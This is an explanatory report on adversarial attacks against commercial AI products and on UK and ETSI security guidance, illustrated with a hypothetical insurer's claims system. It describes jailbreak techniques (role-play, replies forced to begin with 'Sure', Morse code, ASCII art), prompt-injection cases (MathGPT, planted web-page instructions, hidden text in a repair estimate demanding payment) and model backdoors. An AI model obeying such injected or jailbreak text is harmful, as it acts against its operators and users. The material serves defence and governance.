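# Defending commercial AI products against adversarial attack: UK guidance and practice

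## What attacks does a commercial AI product face?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system err, leak information or act for the attacker by exploiting how its model works. The model is the part of the system that developers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. It takes a photograph, a row of figures or a passage of text and returns a grade, a score or more text. Research on these attacks began with spam filters and malware detectors in the 2000s, moved to image recognition about ten years later, and now includes the language models behind chatbots and office assistants.

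Companies sell two broad kinds of model. Predictive models sort or score their inputs, for example by flagging an email as spam or a transaction as possibly fraudulent. Generative models, of which large language models are the best known, produce new content. Predictive models still made up the majority of industrial uses in early 2025, although generative models get most of the attention, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

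Some break-ins at AI companies are not adversarial attacks, because they exploit mistakes that any software firm could make. In 2020 researchers found that Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, had put its source code behind a password but let anyone register for an account. Anyone who did could find the keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a review that Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the case. The review classes a weakness as an AI weakness if it exists only because the product contains a learned model, and as a software weakness if it would remain without the model, though many weaknesses belong to both categories.

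### Why a model can fail without a bug

When a web form lets an attacker slip commands into a database, a programmer can usually find the faulty line of code, rewrite it and release a patch. A model's mistakes can't be traced to a line of code in this way. Its developers start with a large set of numbers, the weights, and a training algorithm adjusts them to reduce the model's error on a set of examples (the "loss"). The result is in effect a boundary through the space of all possible inputs, with "minor damage" on one side, say, and "write-off" on the other. The examples determine where the boundary runs only in the regions they cover, and nobody chose its position elsewhere. The attacker looks for an input that a person would put on one side of the boundary but that lies on the other, and the attack can succeed while the software around the model runs exactly as its programmers intended.

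Researchers have not settled why such inputs are so common and so close to ordinary ones. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues report is that image models rely on features that help predict the right label but do not match human perception. If so, some of the features that make a model accurate also make it vulnerable, which would fit the finding that hardening a model often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

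Retraining is the closest thing to a software patch, though a poor substitute. Training a model on the inputs it got wrong will move its decision boundary, but the boundary may also move in places where nobody wanted a change. Auditors cannot read a model's weights for flaws as they often can with open-source code. Cryptographers can formally prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Companies therefore adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can undo them.

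### An insurer's claims product

A hypothetical UK motor insurer buys a claims product from a software vendor. The product uses an image model to grade the damage in photographs that customers send from their phones, and a second model to turn the details of each claim into a fraud score between 0 and 1. It also includes an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads incoming emails and their attachments, looks up the policy, drafts replies and can propose payments. The vendor trained the image model itself, retrains the fraud model every quarter on the insurer's settled claims, and rents the language model from a large AI company.

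Responsibility for securing each part of an AI product depends on the roles of those involved. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary set of security requirements (the "Code"), defines these roles. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator embeds or deploys one in its own infrastructure, or does so for other businesses under contract. A Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data a system needs to function. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. One organisation can hold several of these roles at once.

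The AI company and the vendor are both Developers, because the AI company made the language model and the vendor adapted it and trained everything else. The insurer is the System Operator. If the vendor also runs the product for the insurer on its own cloud, the vendor is a System Operator too. Data Custodians are harder to identify, and the UK government allows for several in one system. The insurer controls the policy records and settled claims, the vendor controls its training photographs, and the AI company controls the text used to train the language model. Much of that text presumably came from public web pages whose owners never agreed to look after it.

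An organisation's roles also change with the work it does. If the insurer's own data team starts tuning the fraud score, the insurer becomes a Developer as well. A reseller that neither builds nor deploys the product would probably fall outside the Code, though other government codes would cover it.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. This is an optimisation problem: given a model f, an input x and a wanted answer t, find the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = t. An attacker with full access to an image model can calculate how to change each pixel to alter the answer, and a change too small for a person to notice may be enough. Some changes work on almost any input. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber built a single string of text that, when appended to malicious files, got them past Cylance's commercial AI antivirus.

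Criminals seldom compute their adversarial inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing changes to them. The insurer's most likely attacker is similar, a customer who has noticed that a photograph taken at dusk from a low angle gets a higher damage grade.

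People also use the word "evasion" loosely. DSIT describes a man who photographed himself in wigs, put the pictures on forged driving licences in other people's names, and wore the same wigs for the selfie check run by ID.me, a US identity-verification service. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. Vassilev and colleagues put what appears to be the same scheme at $2.5 million and classify it as evasion of face recognition. But the face in the selfie did match the face on the licence. The document check failed, so hardening the face-matching model against tiny pixel changes would not have stopped the fraud.

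### Poisoning and backdoors

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. Some attackers want to ruin the model for everyone, which the operator will probably notice because accuracy falls. Others want to change the model's answers in a few chosen cases, which is much harder to detect.

Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter in their favour. In 2020 someone flooded VirusTotal, a service through which security firms share suspect files, with machine-made variants of one ransomware family. Some of the variants did not run, but the flood still led to the family being misclassified. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Gmail and VirusTotal gave attackers that control because both kept learning from whatever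 strangers sent in. The insurer's fraud score has the same weakness, though exploiting it takes longer. If a fraud ring files small, tidy claims for a year and the insurer settles them, those claims become part of the next quarter's training data.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first demonstration, BadNets in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. The model can perform normally on images without the patch, so ordinary accuracy tests may not detect the backdoor.

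An attacker can also tamper with the finished model instead of the training data. Yuanchun Li and colleagues did this in 2021 with models from Android apps, and DSIT reports that they found 54 vulnerable apps, including apps for face identification, banknote recognition and financial services. In 2023 the firm Mithril Security altered an open language model to give false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, where any vendor could have downloaded it and built on it.

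### Copying and leakage

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it many times. In 2020 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the public interfaces of Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran to build a model that translated almost as well as the live services. The group then used this copy to craft inputs that also worked on the real websites, causing them to produce obscenities or leave out sentences. Theorists have shown that attackers cannot copy a model exactly, but they have little need for an exact copy.

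Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses that a record was included if the model's loss on it is below the average for the training data, because training lowers the loss on the records it uses. Sometimes a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive, as in a medical study of patients with a rare disease. The insurer would face this problem if it trained a model only on customers it had referred to fraud investigators.

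In a model inversion attack, the attacker infers sensitive features of the training data from the model's outputs. For example, if a face-recognition service has one category for each enrolled person, the attacker can adjust an image step by step until the service reports high confidence in one name. The image will come to resemble that person, but it will not reproduce the original photograph. Language models can leak the training text itself. Researchers have given them one sentence of a *New York Times* article and extracted more of the text piece by piece.

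The evidence of harm is uneven. Vassilev and colleagues devote a section each to real-world evasion and real-world poisoning, but have none for these privacy attacks, which they describe almost entirely from research. This may be because few people attempt them, or because victims do not notice an attacker who only asks questions and breaks nothing.

### Attacks through language

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. For example, the user tells it to play a character who never declines, or to begin every reply with "Sure". Others put the request in a form that the model can process but that its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code or a less common language. One research team drew the forbidden word as a picture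 made of keyboard characters, and chatbots that had refused the request when the word was written normally gave the harmful answer.

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although the application's developers meant it as data. It is direct when the user types it in. MathGPT, a public web application, used the language model GPT-3 to turn users' maths questions into Python code, and then ran the code. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp entered text that overrode the application's instructions and made it run his own code. He reached the host computer's settings and the application's secret key for GPT-3, and could have crashed the service or used up its budget. The operators changed the key and filtered certain prompts. The filter leaves the model as vulnerable to injection as before, so an attacker can try other wording.

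The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page. The attacker is then a third party, and the user is often the victim. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions planted in a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat trick the user into revealing personal details. The user only had to have the page open in the browser while chatting, even without asking about it.

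This is probably the most pressing attack for the insurer, because the assistant's job is to read messages from people who want money. It takes no technical skill to add a line of white text on a white background to a repair estimate, telling the assistant to propose payment in full. The risk grows with what the model can do. The assistant looks up policies and proposes payments, so it is already an AI agent, meaning a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

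### What the attacker knows, and when the attack enters

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its design and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume they do to see how a defence performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers.

An attacker who can only query a model can often find an input that evades it in fewer than 1,000 queries. They vary the input and watch how the confidence score changes, or just when the final label flips. Partial knowledge of the model also helps. Researchers at the antivirus firm Kaspersky attacked one of their company's own malware detectors knowing only which features of a file it measured, and most of their altered malware went undetected.

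An attacker can also practise on a substitute model. In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security trained a copy of Proofpoint's commercial email filter, learned from it what sort of message scored well, and wrote malicious emails that the live filter rated favourably. Similarly, attack strings developed on a freely downloadable language model can work on closed commercial ones. The vendor in the insurer's case should therefore expect secrecy about its models to do little more than slow an attacker down.

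Attacks also differ in when they can happen. Poisoning requires access before or during training, while most other attacks require only a working product.

| Attack | When it enters | What the attacker needs | How it might look at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | A way to submit inputs | A staged or edited photograph raises the damage grade |
| Data poisoning | Training and every retraining | A way to get records into the training data | A ring's settled claims teach the fraud score that its pattern is safe |
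| Backdoor | Training or supply of the model; the trigger comes in use | Influence over data or model, then an input with the trigger | A certain sticker on a bumper always yields "write-off" |
| Model extraction | In use | Many queries and their answers | Someone with access to the scoring interface copies the fraud score |
| Membership inference | In use | Queries, and the record in question | An outsider learns that a named person's claim was in the fraud data |
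| Model inversion | In use | Queries, preferably with confidence scores | An outsider reconstructs typical traits of claims marked as fraud |
| Jailbreak | In use | A user's access | A claims handler gets the assistant to draft a threatening letter |
| Direct prompt injection | In use | A user's access | A dishonest handler types in text that overrides the payment rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | In use | A way to place text where the assistant will read it | Hidden text in a repair estimate calls for payment in full |

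Attacks often have to be prevented at an earlier stage than the one at which they occur. DSIT lists susceptibility to altered inputs as a weakness of the development phase, although the altered inputs arrive only after deployment. The insurer, for example, receives the doctored photographs, but only the vendor can retrain the model that misgrades them.

### The shared catalogues

Security teams need common names for these attacks. Several catalogues exist, and the NIST taxonomy is the one to use for definitions. NIST issued the first version in January 2024 and the current one in March 2025, with a reworked part on generative AI and a new index of attacks. One of its six authors comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. The taxonomy classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt a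 service, to corrupt its results, to extract private information and, for generative models, to get round restrictions on misuse. Each class has a code number, so a tester's report and a supplier's contract can refer to the same thing. The taxonomy also covers defences and their limits. It is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is closer to a casebook. It breaks attacks down into the attacker's tactics and techniques, like ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue that many security teams already use for ordinary hacking. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, in which a team works out who might attack its system and how. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) observes that teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook risks or reduce them to box-ticking.

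The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE (2026) reports that one project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies as part of an expansion into language models and agents. In an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map how attacks unfold and identify the steps attackers rely on, which are natural places for defences. The number of cases in ATLAS does not show how often attacks happen, because researchers staged many of them, including those against Cylance and Proofpoint, which no criminal is known to have followed up.

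OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its "Top 10" of weaknesses in web applications, publishes shorter and more practical lists. Its Top 10 for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. A developer can go through it in an afternoon, which nobody could do with the NIST taxonomy, but ten items cannot cover everything, and the list is not designed for image models such as the insurer's. The UK government cites OWASP's work at the head of each of the first nine of the Code's thirteen principles.

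## What does UK guidance ask of the companies that build and run AI?

UK guidance on AI security is voluntary. Companies that follow it will train their staff, work out who might attack their products, record where their training data came from and test products before release. Most of the guidance doesn't specify how secure a product has to be, and it sets no limit on how often attacks can succeed before a product is too weak to sell.

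### From principles to a standard

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on computer security. For its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the NCSC examined a generic machine-learning project from an attacker's perspective and identified weak points at each stage, from setting requirements to retiring the model. It concluded that no one will ever be able to guarantee complete security against adversaries, and that many defences in the research literature were imperfect or unproven outside research. It therefore offered principles rather than a checklist or a scheme for grading products. It advised teams to work out how a model failure would affect the whole system, and to put ordinary if-then rules around the model where its limitations required them.

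In November 2023 the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI system development, covering design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Nineteen international partners endorsed them, and the UK government based the Code on them.

DSIT consulted on 12 draft principles between 15 May and 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. It reported that 80% supported the plan, though the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) shows that only 116 respondents answered that question. The question covered both a voluntary code and a global standard based on it, so someone who wanted the standard but preferred binding rules could reasonably have answered yes. The 80% figure is good evidence that respondents wanted common security requirements, but weaker evidence that they wanted those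 requirements to be voluntary.

Respondents were less satisfied with the level of detail. Of the 107 who answered, 45% thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, 32% did not, and the rest did not know. In its reply, the government called the 45% a majority, although it is less than half. Officials still kept the Code short and commissioned a separate implementation guide.

The government published both documents on 31 January 2025 and took them to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It chose ETSI over other standards bodies because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The wording hardly changed, so a description of the Code's provisions also applies to both ETSI texts.

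### Requirements and recommendations

In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as in standards documents. The Code is voluntary, but the UK government expects companies that follow it to meet every "shall" as a minimum. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, wrote the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* for DSIT, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. He expects these companies to follow the recommendations too, unless the type of model makes one inapplicable.

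The Code has 13 principles, divided into 72 numbered provisions; ETSI (2025) gave the same number of provisions for its specification. Of these, 49 are requirements, worded with "shall", and 23 are recommendations, worded only with "should". Recommendations are more common in Principles 9 and 12, on testing and monitoring, where they make up seven of the ten provisions, against 16 of 62 in the rest of the Code. A company can therefore meet all the requirements while doing fairly little to find out whether its defences work.

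The provisions that bear most directly on adversarial attack show the same pattern.

| Provision | Content | Who acts | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Developers, System Operators | Shall |
| 3.1 | Analyse threats and manage risks | Developers, System Operators | Shall, but "should" for covering AI-specific attacks |
| 3.2 | Pass on threats that Developers cannot resolve | Developers, then System Operators | Shall |
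| 6.2 | Control attacks that come through an external interface | Developers | Shall |
| 7.3 | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Developers, System Operators | Shall |
| 8.1.2 | Release cryptographic hashes of model components | Developers | Shall |
| 8.2.1 | Record the source and date of training data | Developers | Should |
| 9.2.1 | Use independent security testers | Developers, System Operators | Should |
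| 9.4 | Check whether outputs expose the model or its training data | Developers | Should |
| 11.2 | Test a major update as if it were a new model | Developers | Should |
| 12.2 | Analyse logs for attacks and unexpected behaviour | System Operators | Should |

The final text of the Code doesn't always match what officials said they had decided. According to the government's response to the consultation, provision 3.4, on continuous monitoring of infrastructure, changed from "should" to "shall", but the published Code and the ETSI standard both use "should".

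### The thirteen principles

The design phase has four principles. Under Principle 1, all staff need to keep up with AI threats, and developers need training in secure coding for AI. Principle 2 begins with a written assessment, completed before anything is built, of the problem and the security risks of using AI to solve it. Sotiropoulos points out that a simpler, single-purpose algorithm may be a better choice than a language model if the job is only to summarise text or gauge its tone. Principle 2 also includes Provision 2.2, on withstanding attack, and the limits on what an AI system may do in other systems. Principle 3 covers threat modelling.

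Principle 4 covers human oversight. If a company uses a human check as a defence, provision 4.3 requires it to build and verify technical measures that make the check effective. For the motor insurer's hypothetical claims assistant, a handler who clicks "approve" on every payment it proposes would not be enough. Sotiropoulos recommends showing reviewers the reasons behind an output and measuring how often they judge outputs correctly.

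The development phase has five principles. Under Principle 5, companies keep an inventory of their models and data and check the data for harmful content. They have to repeat the checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which seems to include the quarterly retraining of the insurer's fraud score.

Principle 6 covers infrastructure. Many Developers offer an API, an interface through which customers' software sends queries to the model, and provision 6.2 requires controls on attacks made through it. Its example is a cap on the rate of queries, which would slow down someone trying to copy a model or find an input that fools it. The Code gives no figure for the cap. An attacker can often evade a model with fewer than 1,000 queries, so a limit of 100 a day would delay them by ten days at most, and less if they had several accounts.

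Principle 7, on suppliers, requires a company that intends to use a released model to re-run evaluations on it (7.3) rather than just trust the published scores. This should expose a model that performs worse than its maker claims, but it may well miss a backdoor whose trigger is not among the test inputs.

Principle 8 requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply (8.1.2). A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The insurer can compute the hash of the image model it receives and compare it with the vendor's. If they differ, the file was altered on the way. The check can't detect poisoning that happened before the vendor computed the hash, and the insurer can't run it on the rented language model, because that file never leaves the AI company's servers. The draft only recommended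 releasing hashes, but the government made it a requirement after respondents asked for the change.

The rest of Principle 8 concerns records. Developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all, so provision 8.2 requires them to document how they obtained public training data and how the model uses it. Provision 8.2.1 adds the address of each web page and the time of collection. With these details, a Developer could check whether a page reported as poisoned was in its training set. The Code describes them as the minimum, but 8.2.1 is only a "should" provision.

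Principle 9 requires a security assessment before release and further testing by the System Operator before deployment. It recommends using independent testers (9.2.1) and checking whether users can reconstruct a model's hidden workings or training data from its answers (9.4). The check in 9.4 is the Code's most direct response to model extraction and inversion.

The deployment phase consists of Principle 10, on communication. System Operators tell End-users how the system uses their data and how it may fail. Developers and System Operators should also help End-users and "Affected Entities" during and after a security incident. The definitions leave a gap, because Affected Entities are people and technologies that the system does *not* directly affect. If the other driver in a collision gets a high fraud score, the product has directly affected them without their using it, so they are neither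 an End-user nor an Affected Entity. This is probably a drafting slip, though ETSI copied it into the standard.

In the maintenance phase, Principle 11 requires Developers to supply security updates where they can, and recommends that they test a major update as they would a new model (11.2). It does not define "major". Most people would call it major if the AI company replaced the language model behind the insurer's assistant, but a quarterly retraining of the fraud score is harder to classify, and that is when poisoned claims would take effect. Principle 12 requires System Operators to log what the system and its users do (12.1) but only recommends that they analyse the logs (12.2), so a company could meet the requirement without anyone reading them.

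Principle 13 covers the secure disposal of models and data. It is the only principle for the end of a system's life, and DSIT added it after the consultation.

### What counts as withstanding an attack?

Provision 2.2 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", which comes closer to requiring a result than anything else in the Code. The government added the provision after the 2024 draft, at the suggestion of a few respondents.

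Provision 2.2 does not set a measurable standard. If it is read strictly, no company could comply, since the NCSC holds that complete security is unattainable and the Code itself accepts, in 3.4, that AI systems still carry a higher level of risk after a company has applied its controls. A looser reading would let almost any company comply. If one image model resists 60% of doctored photographs and another resists 99%, both vendors could claim to satisfy the provision, because it does not specify which attacks to try, how strong they should be or how many may succeed.

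It is also unclear which attacks provision 2.2 covers. The Code's glossary defines an adversarial attack by its "specially crafted inputs" and includes data poisoning, but it describes model inversion as a privacy attack, so a Developer might conclude that 2.2 does not cover leakage. The Code mentions prompt injection in its introduction but not in any of its 72 provisions.

Sotiropoulos sets out a series of steps for a company to follow, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. The company models the threats to its system, both ordinary and AI-specific, and chooses standard controls against them. It documents each control and writes a test case to check whether it works. Then it plans how to notice an attack, respond and recover.

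He illustrates each provision with four kinds of organisation, one of them a mid-size software company that adapts a freely available model to detect fraudulent transactions. For provision 2.2, this company builds in controls against poisoning, evasion, model extraction and privacy attacks, using the OWASP AI Exchange as its reference. The claims vendor might similarly add photographs taken at dusk from a low angle to its training set, as a control against customers who photograph damage that way. The test case would be a separate batch of dusk photographs in which an engineer has already graded the damage.

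An auditor could ask to see all of this, which is an improvement on the wording of 2.2 alone. But the vendor still decides how many of the dusk photographs its model has to grade correctly. Sotiropoulos does not cover how to verify that a company has met each provision, because standards bodies write separate specifications for that.

### A threat model for the insurer

Under Principle 3, the insurer and the vendor both analyse threats, since each sees a different part of the product. They could start by drawing the three paths along which photographs, claim details and emails reach the product's models. For a fraud detector, Sotiropoulos advises including the development environment in the analysis as well as the live system. That adds a fourth path, along which settled claims return to the vendor for retraining.

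Next the team marks the points where outsiders can supply input. All four paths start with people the insurer doesn't control, although the settled claims arrive months later and look like the insurer's own data. For each point, the team goes through a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, lists the attacks that apply, and records how likely each one is and how much damage it could do. The ratings below are illustrative.

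| Threat | Likelihood | Damage | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a repair estimate calls for payment | High | High | The insurer requires a handler to approve payments; the vendor limits what the assistant can propose |
| A doctored or staged photograph raises a damage grade | High | Moderate for each claim | The vendor retrains the image model; the insurer inspects vehicles in costly claims |
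| A fraud ring's settled claims shift the fraud score | Low | High, because it affects later claims too | The insurer reviews claims before they enter the training data; the vendor compares old and new scores |
| Someone replaces the image model's file in transit | Low | High | The vendor releases a hash; the insurer checks it |
| A user of the scoring interface copies the fraud model | Low | Moderate | The vendor caps queries and returns less precise scores |

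The ratings depend on how a company uses its product. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, indirect prompt injection is a high risk for a chatbot that helps with recruitment but a low risk when the same chatbot summarises internal documents. The risk is also high for the insurer's assistant, because it can trigger payments. Provision 3.1.3 lets the System Operator choose controls based on their cost and its own tolerance for risk. An insurer might reasonably decide to inspect vehicles only when a claim exceeds £2,000, and accept some losses below that.

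Under 3.1.2, the vendor also has to manage the risk from functions the product doesn't need. If the language model accepts audio but the assistant never handles any, the vendor should block audio input, because an attacker could try to use it. The team also revisits the threat model whenever someone changes a setting (3.1.1). For instance, raising the fraud score at which a claim goes to an investigator lets a fraud ring submit claims with higher scores without having them investigated.

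Provision 3.2 requires Developers to tell System Operators about threats that the Developers cannot resolve. Sotiropoulos gives an example close to the insurer's case, in which the maker of a chatbot that summarises documents warns the operator about indirect prompt injection, and the operator adds checks on PDF files. The insurer would in turn have to explain the threat to its claims handlers, since they are End-users.

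Warnings can fail to reach the insurer. The company that made the language model has no contract with the insurer and may not know the insurer exists. Sotiropoulos suggests that such companies publish known risks in their technical documentation, which works if the vendor or the insurer reads it. A reseller between the vendor and the insurer would add to the problem, because it is probably outside the Code and no provision would oblige it to forward a warning, a hash or an update. The insurer's own duty to investigate an external provider (2.7) is a partial remedy, provided the insurer asks who made the product.

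### Voluntary or binding?

The main argument for flexible, voluntary rules is that the field is young. Attackers keep finding new methods, and a rule requiring today's defences could leave companies paying for ones that no longer work. DSIT removed fixed time periods from the draft to avoid being too prescriptive. It also cut back the testing rules in Principle 9 after some respondents objected to their detail and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Another argument is the cost to small organisations. The Code is meant for charities and two-person software firms as well as multinationals, and some respondents agreed with DSIT that regulation would burden smaller companies most.

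A minority wanted DSIT to make the requirements mandatory at once. DSIT's summary gives little of their reasoning, but the Code's wording suggests an argument. Provision 3.1.3 lets a company base its defences on its own tolerance for risk, even though other people may bear part of the loss. If the fraud model leaks who was under investigation, the policyholders suffer more than the insurer. Buyers also find it hard to reward good security. A vendor that pays for independent testers has higher costs than one that doesn't, and if neither has to publish results, the insurer may well choose the cheaper product.

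The UK government replied that following the Code would help companies stand out from their competitors, and that a successful attack costs more than good security. The government may be right, but it had little evidence. Of the 65 organisations that answered, 62% said the requirements would have financial or other effects on them, but very few supplied figures.

Because the field is young, it was reasonable to leave a numerical threshold out of 2.2. There was no agreed way to measure resistance to attack across products as different as image graders and chatbots, and a bad threshold could have been worse than none. But the field's youth does not justify making independent testing optional. Even without an agreed pass mark, a tester can report which attacks they tried and how many succeeded, and a buyer could compare two such reports. A shortage of qualified testers would be a stronger reason.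 Some respondents did expect trouble finding expertise, but a study that DSIT commissioned in response found a significant number of suppliers in the UK market whose services correspond to parts of the Code.

### What the ETSI standard changes

A technical specification such as TS 104 223 has less formal authority than a European standard such as EN 304 223. National standards organisations voted on EN 304 223, as Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports, and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Using it is still voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

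Apart from the numbering, the provisions in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) match the Code's almost word for word. Provision 2.2 becomes 5.1.2-2, which still uses the word "withstand" without saying how to measure this. Independent testing is still a recommendation ("should"). The definition of End-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects, although the Code is now a separate document.

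The ETSI standard differs from the Code mostly in who has to act. ETSI extends the definition of System Operator to organisations responsible for a system's "ongoing maintenance". The claims vendor could therefore count as a System Operator if it maintained the product on the insurer's own servers, whereas under the Code it might be only a Developer. ETSI also notes how the roles can correspond to those in the EU's AI Act, which helps British companies that sell in Europe. It leaves out the Code's table of example organisations, including the line that puts pure resellers outside the scope. ETSI described vendors as part of the audience when it launched the earlier specification, but the standard has no separate role for them, so a firm that only resells models is in much the same position as under the Code.

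The UK government promised to bring the Code into line with the standard. In January 2026 the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that it expected this to happen soon, but in March 2026 the government's website still carried the January 2025 text. The Code and the standard differ so little that a company that already follows the Code should have little to change.

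The standard has a companion guide, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025). The UK submitted Sotiropoulos's guide as the basis for it. Companies can conform to the standard without following the companion guide. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* says a further ETSI report, TR 104 159, will cover the risks of generative AI. That report might fill the gap on prompt injection.

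ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, cites another document, TS 104 216, as its guide to evaluating a system against each provision. In January 2026, a month after ETSI adopted the standard, techUK described that guide as still in development. The same month, ETSI (2026) released TS 104 008, a method for assessing AI systems continuously as they change, in place of occasional audits. This would suit a fraud model that changes every quarter, but the method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security, and its main purpose is to support monitoring under the EU's AI Act. Some respondents to the 2024 consultation had asked for a certification scheme to prove adherence to the Code, and DSIT answered that it was still in discussions with the certification industry. An insurer whose supplier claims to meet the Code or EN 304 223 should therefore ask who checked the claim and what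 tests they ran.

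## How can a predictive model withstand crafted inputs?

The Code requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks but gives no way to measure whether they do. Researchers measure this for models that classify or score by limiting how far an attacker may change an input, attacking the model within that limit, and counting how many of its answers stay correct. The best-defended image models keep well over half of their answers correct under such attacks, while an undefended model may keep none. But the usual limits apply to pixel edits, and most people who try to fool an insurer will probably use other methods.

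### Measuring resistance

To test different models against the same attack, testers fix a limit ε on the size of the attacker's change δ to the input. The attack on a model f succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y, where x is the original input and y is its correct answer.

Two common measures of the size of δ are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value in the input. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 levels, which people seldom notice. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that an ℓ2 size of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

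A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one to cause an error. Clean accuracy can be measured directly, but measured robust accuracy depends on the skill of the attack, and a better attack can only lower it.

### Adversarial training

The most successful practical defence is to attack the model while it is still learning. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

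min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the training data. The inner "max" is the attacker's problem, and the outer "min" is the developer's. Nobody can solve either exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates both, one batch of images at a time:

1. It moves each image to a random point within ε of the original.
2. It calculates, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
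3. It shifts every value a little in the harmful direction and pulls back any that has gone past ε. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels, and takes the next batch.

The repeated search in steps 2 and 3 is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds of it, with shifts of 2 levels and a limit of 8, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against a one-step attack and to 45.8% against 20-step PGD, which shows how much a robust accuracy figure depends on the tester's effort.

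Training with a single large step takes less compute but doesn't work well. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way with a large ε, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

If the method's inner search misses the worst δ, the trained model remains exposed to it. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were nearly all alike, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using the same gradient information would do much better, and later evidence supports this. By late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models, listed their method at 44.04% accuracy under a stronger, standardised set of attacks, less than two percentage points below the figure they had reported.

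Adversarial training also helps against attackers who can't see inside the model. When Mądry and colleagues crafted inputs on an ordinarily trained copy of their network and tried them on the defended one, its accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Inputs crafted on a copy with the same adversarial training cut it to 64.2%. A fraudster practising on a standard model downloaded from the internet is closer to the first case.

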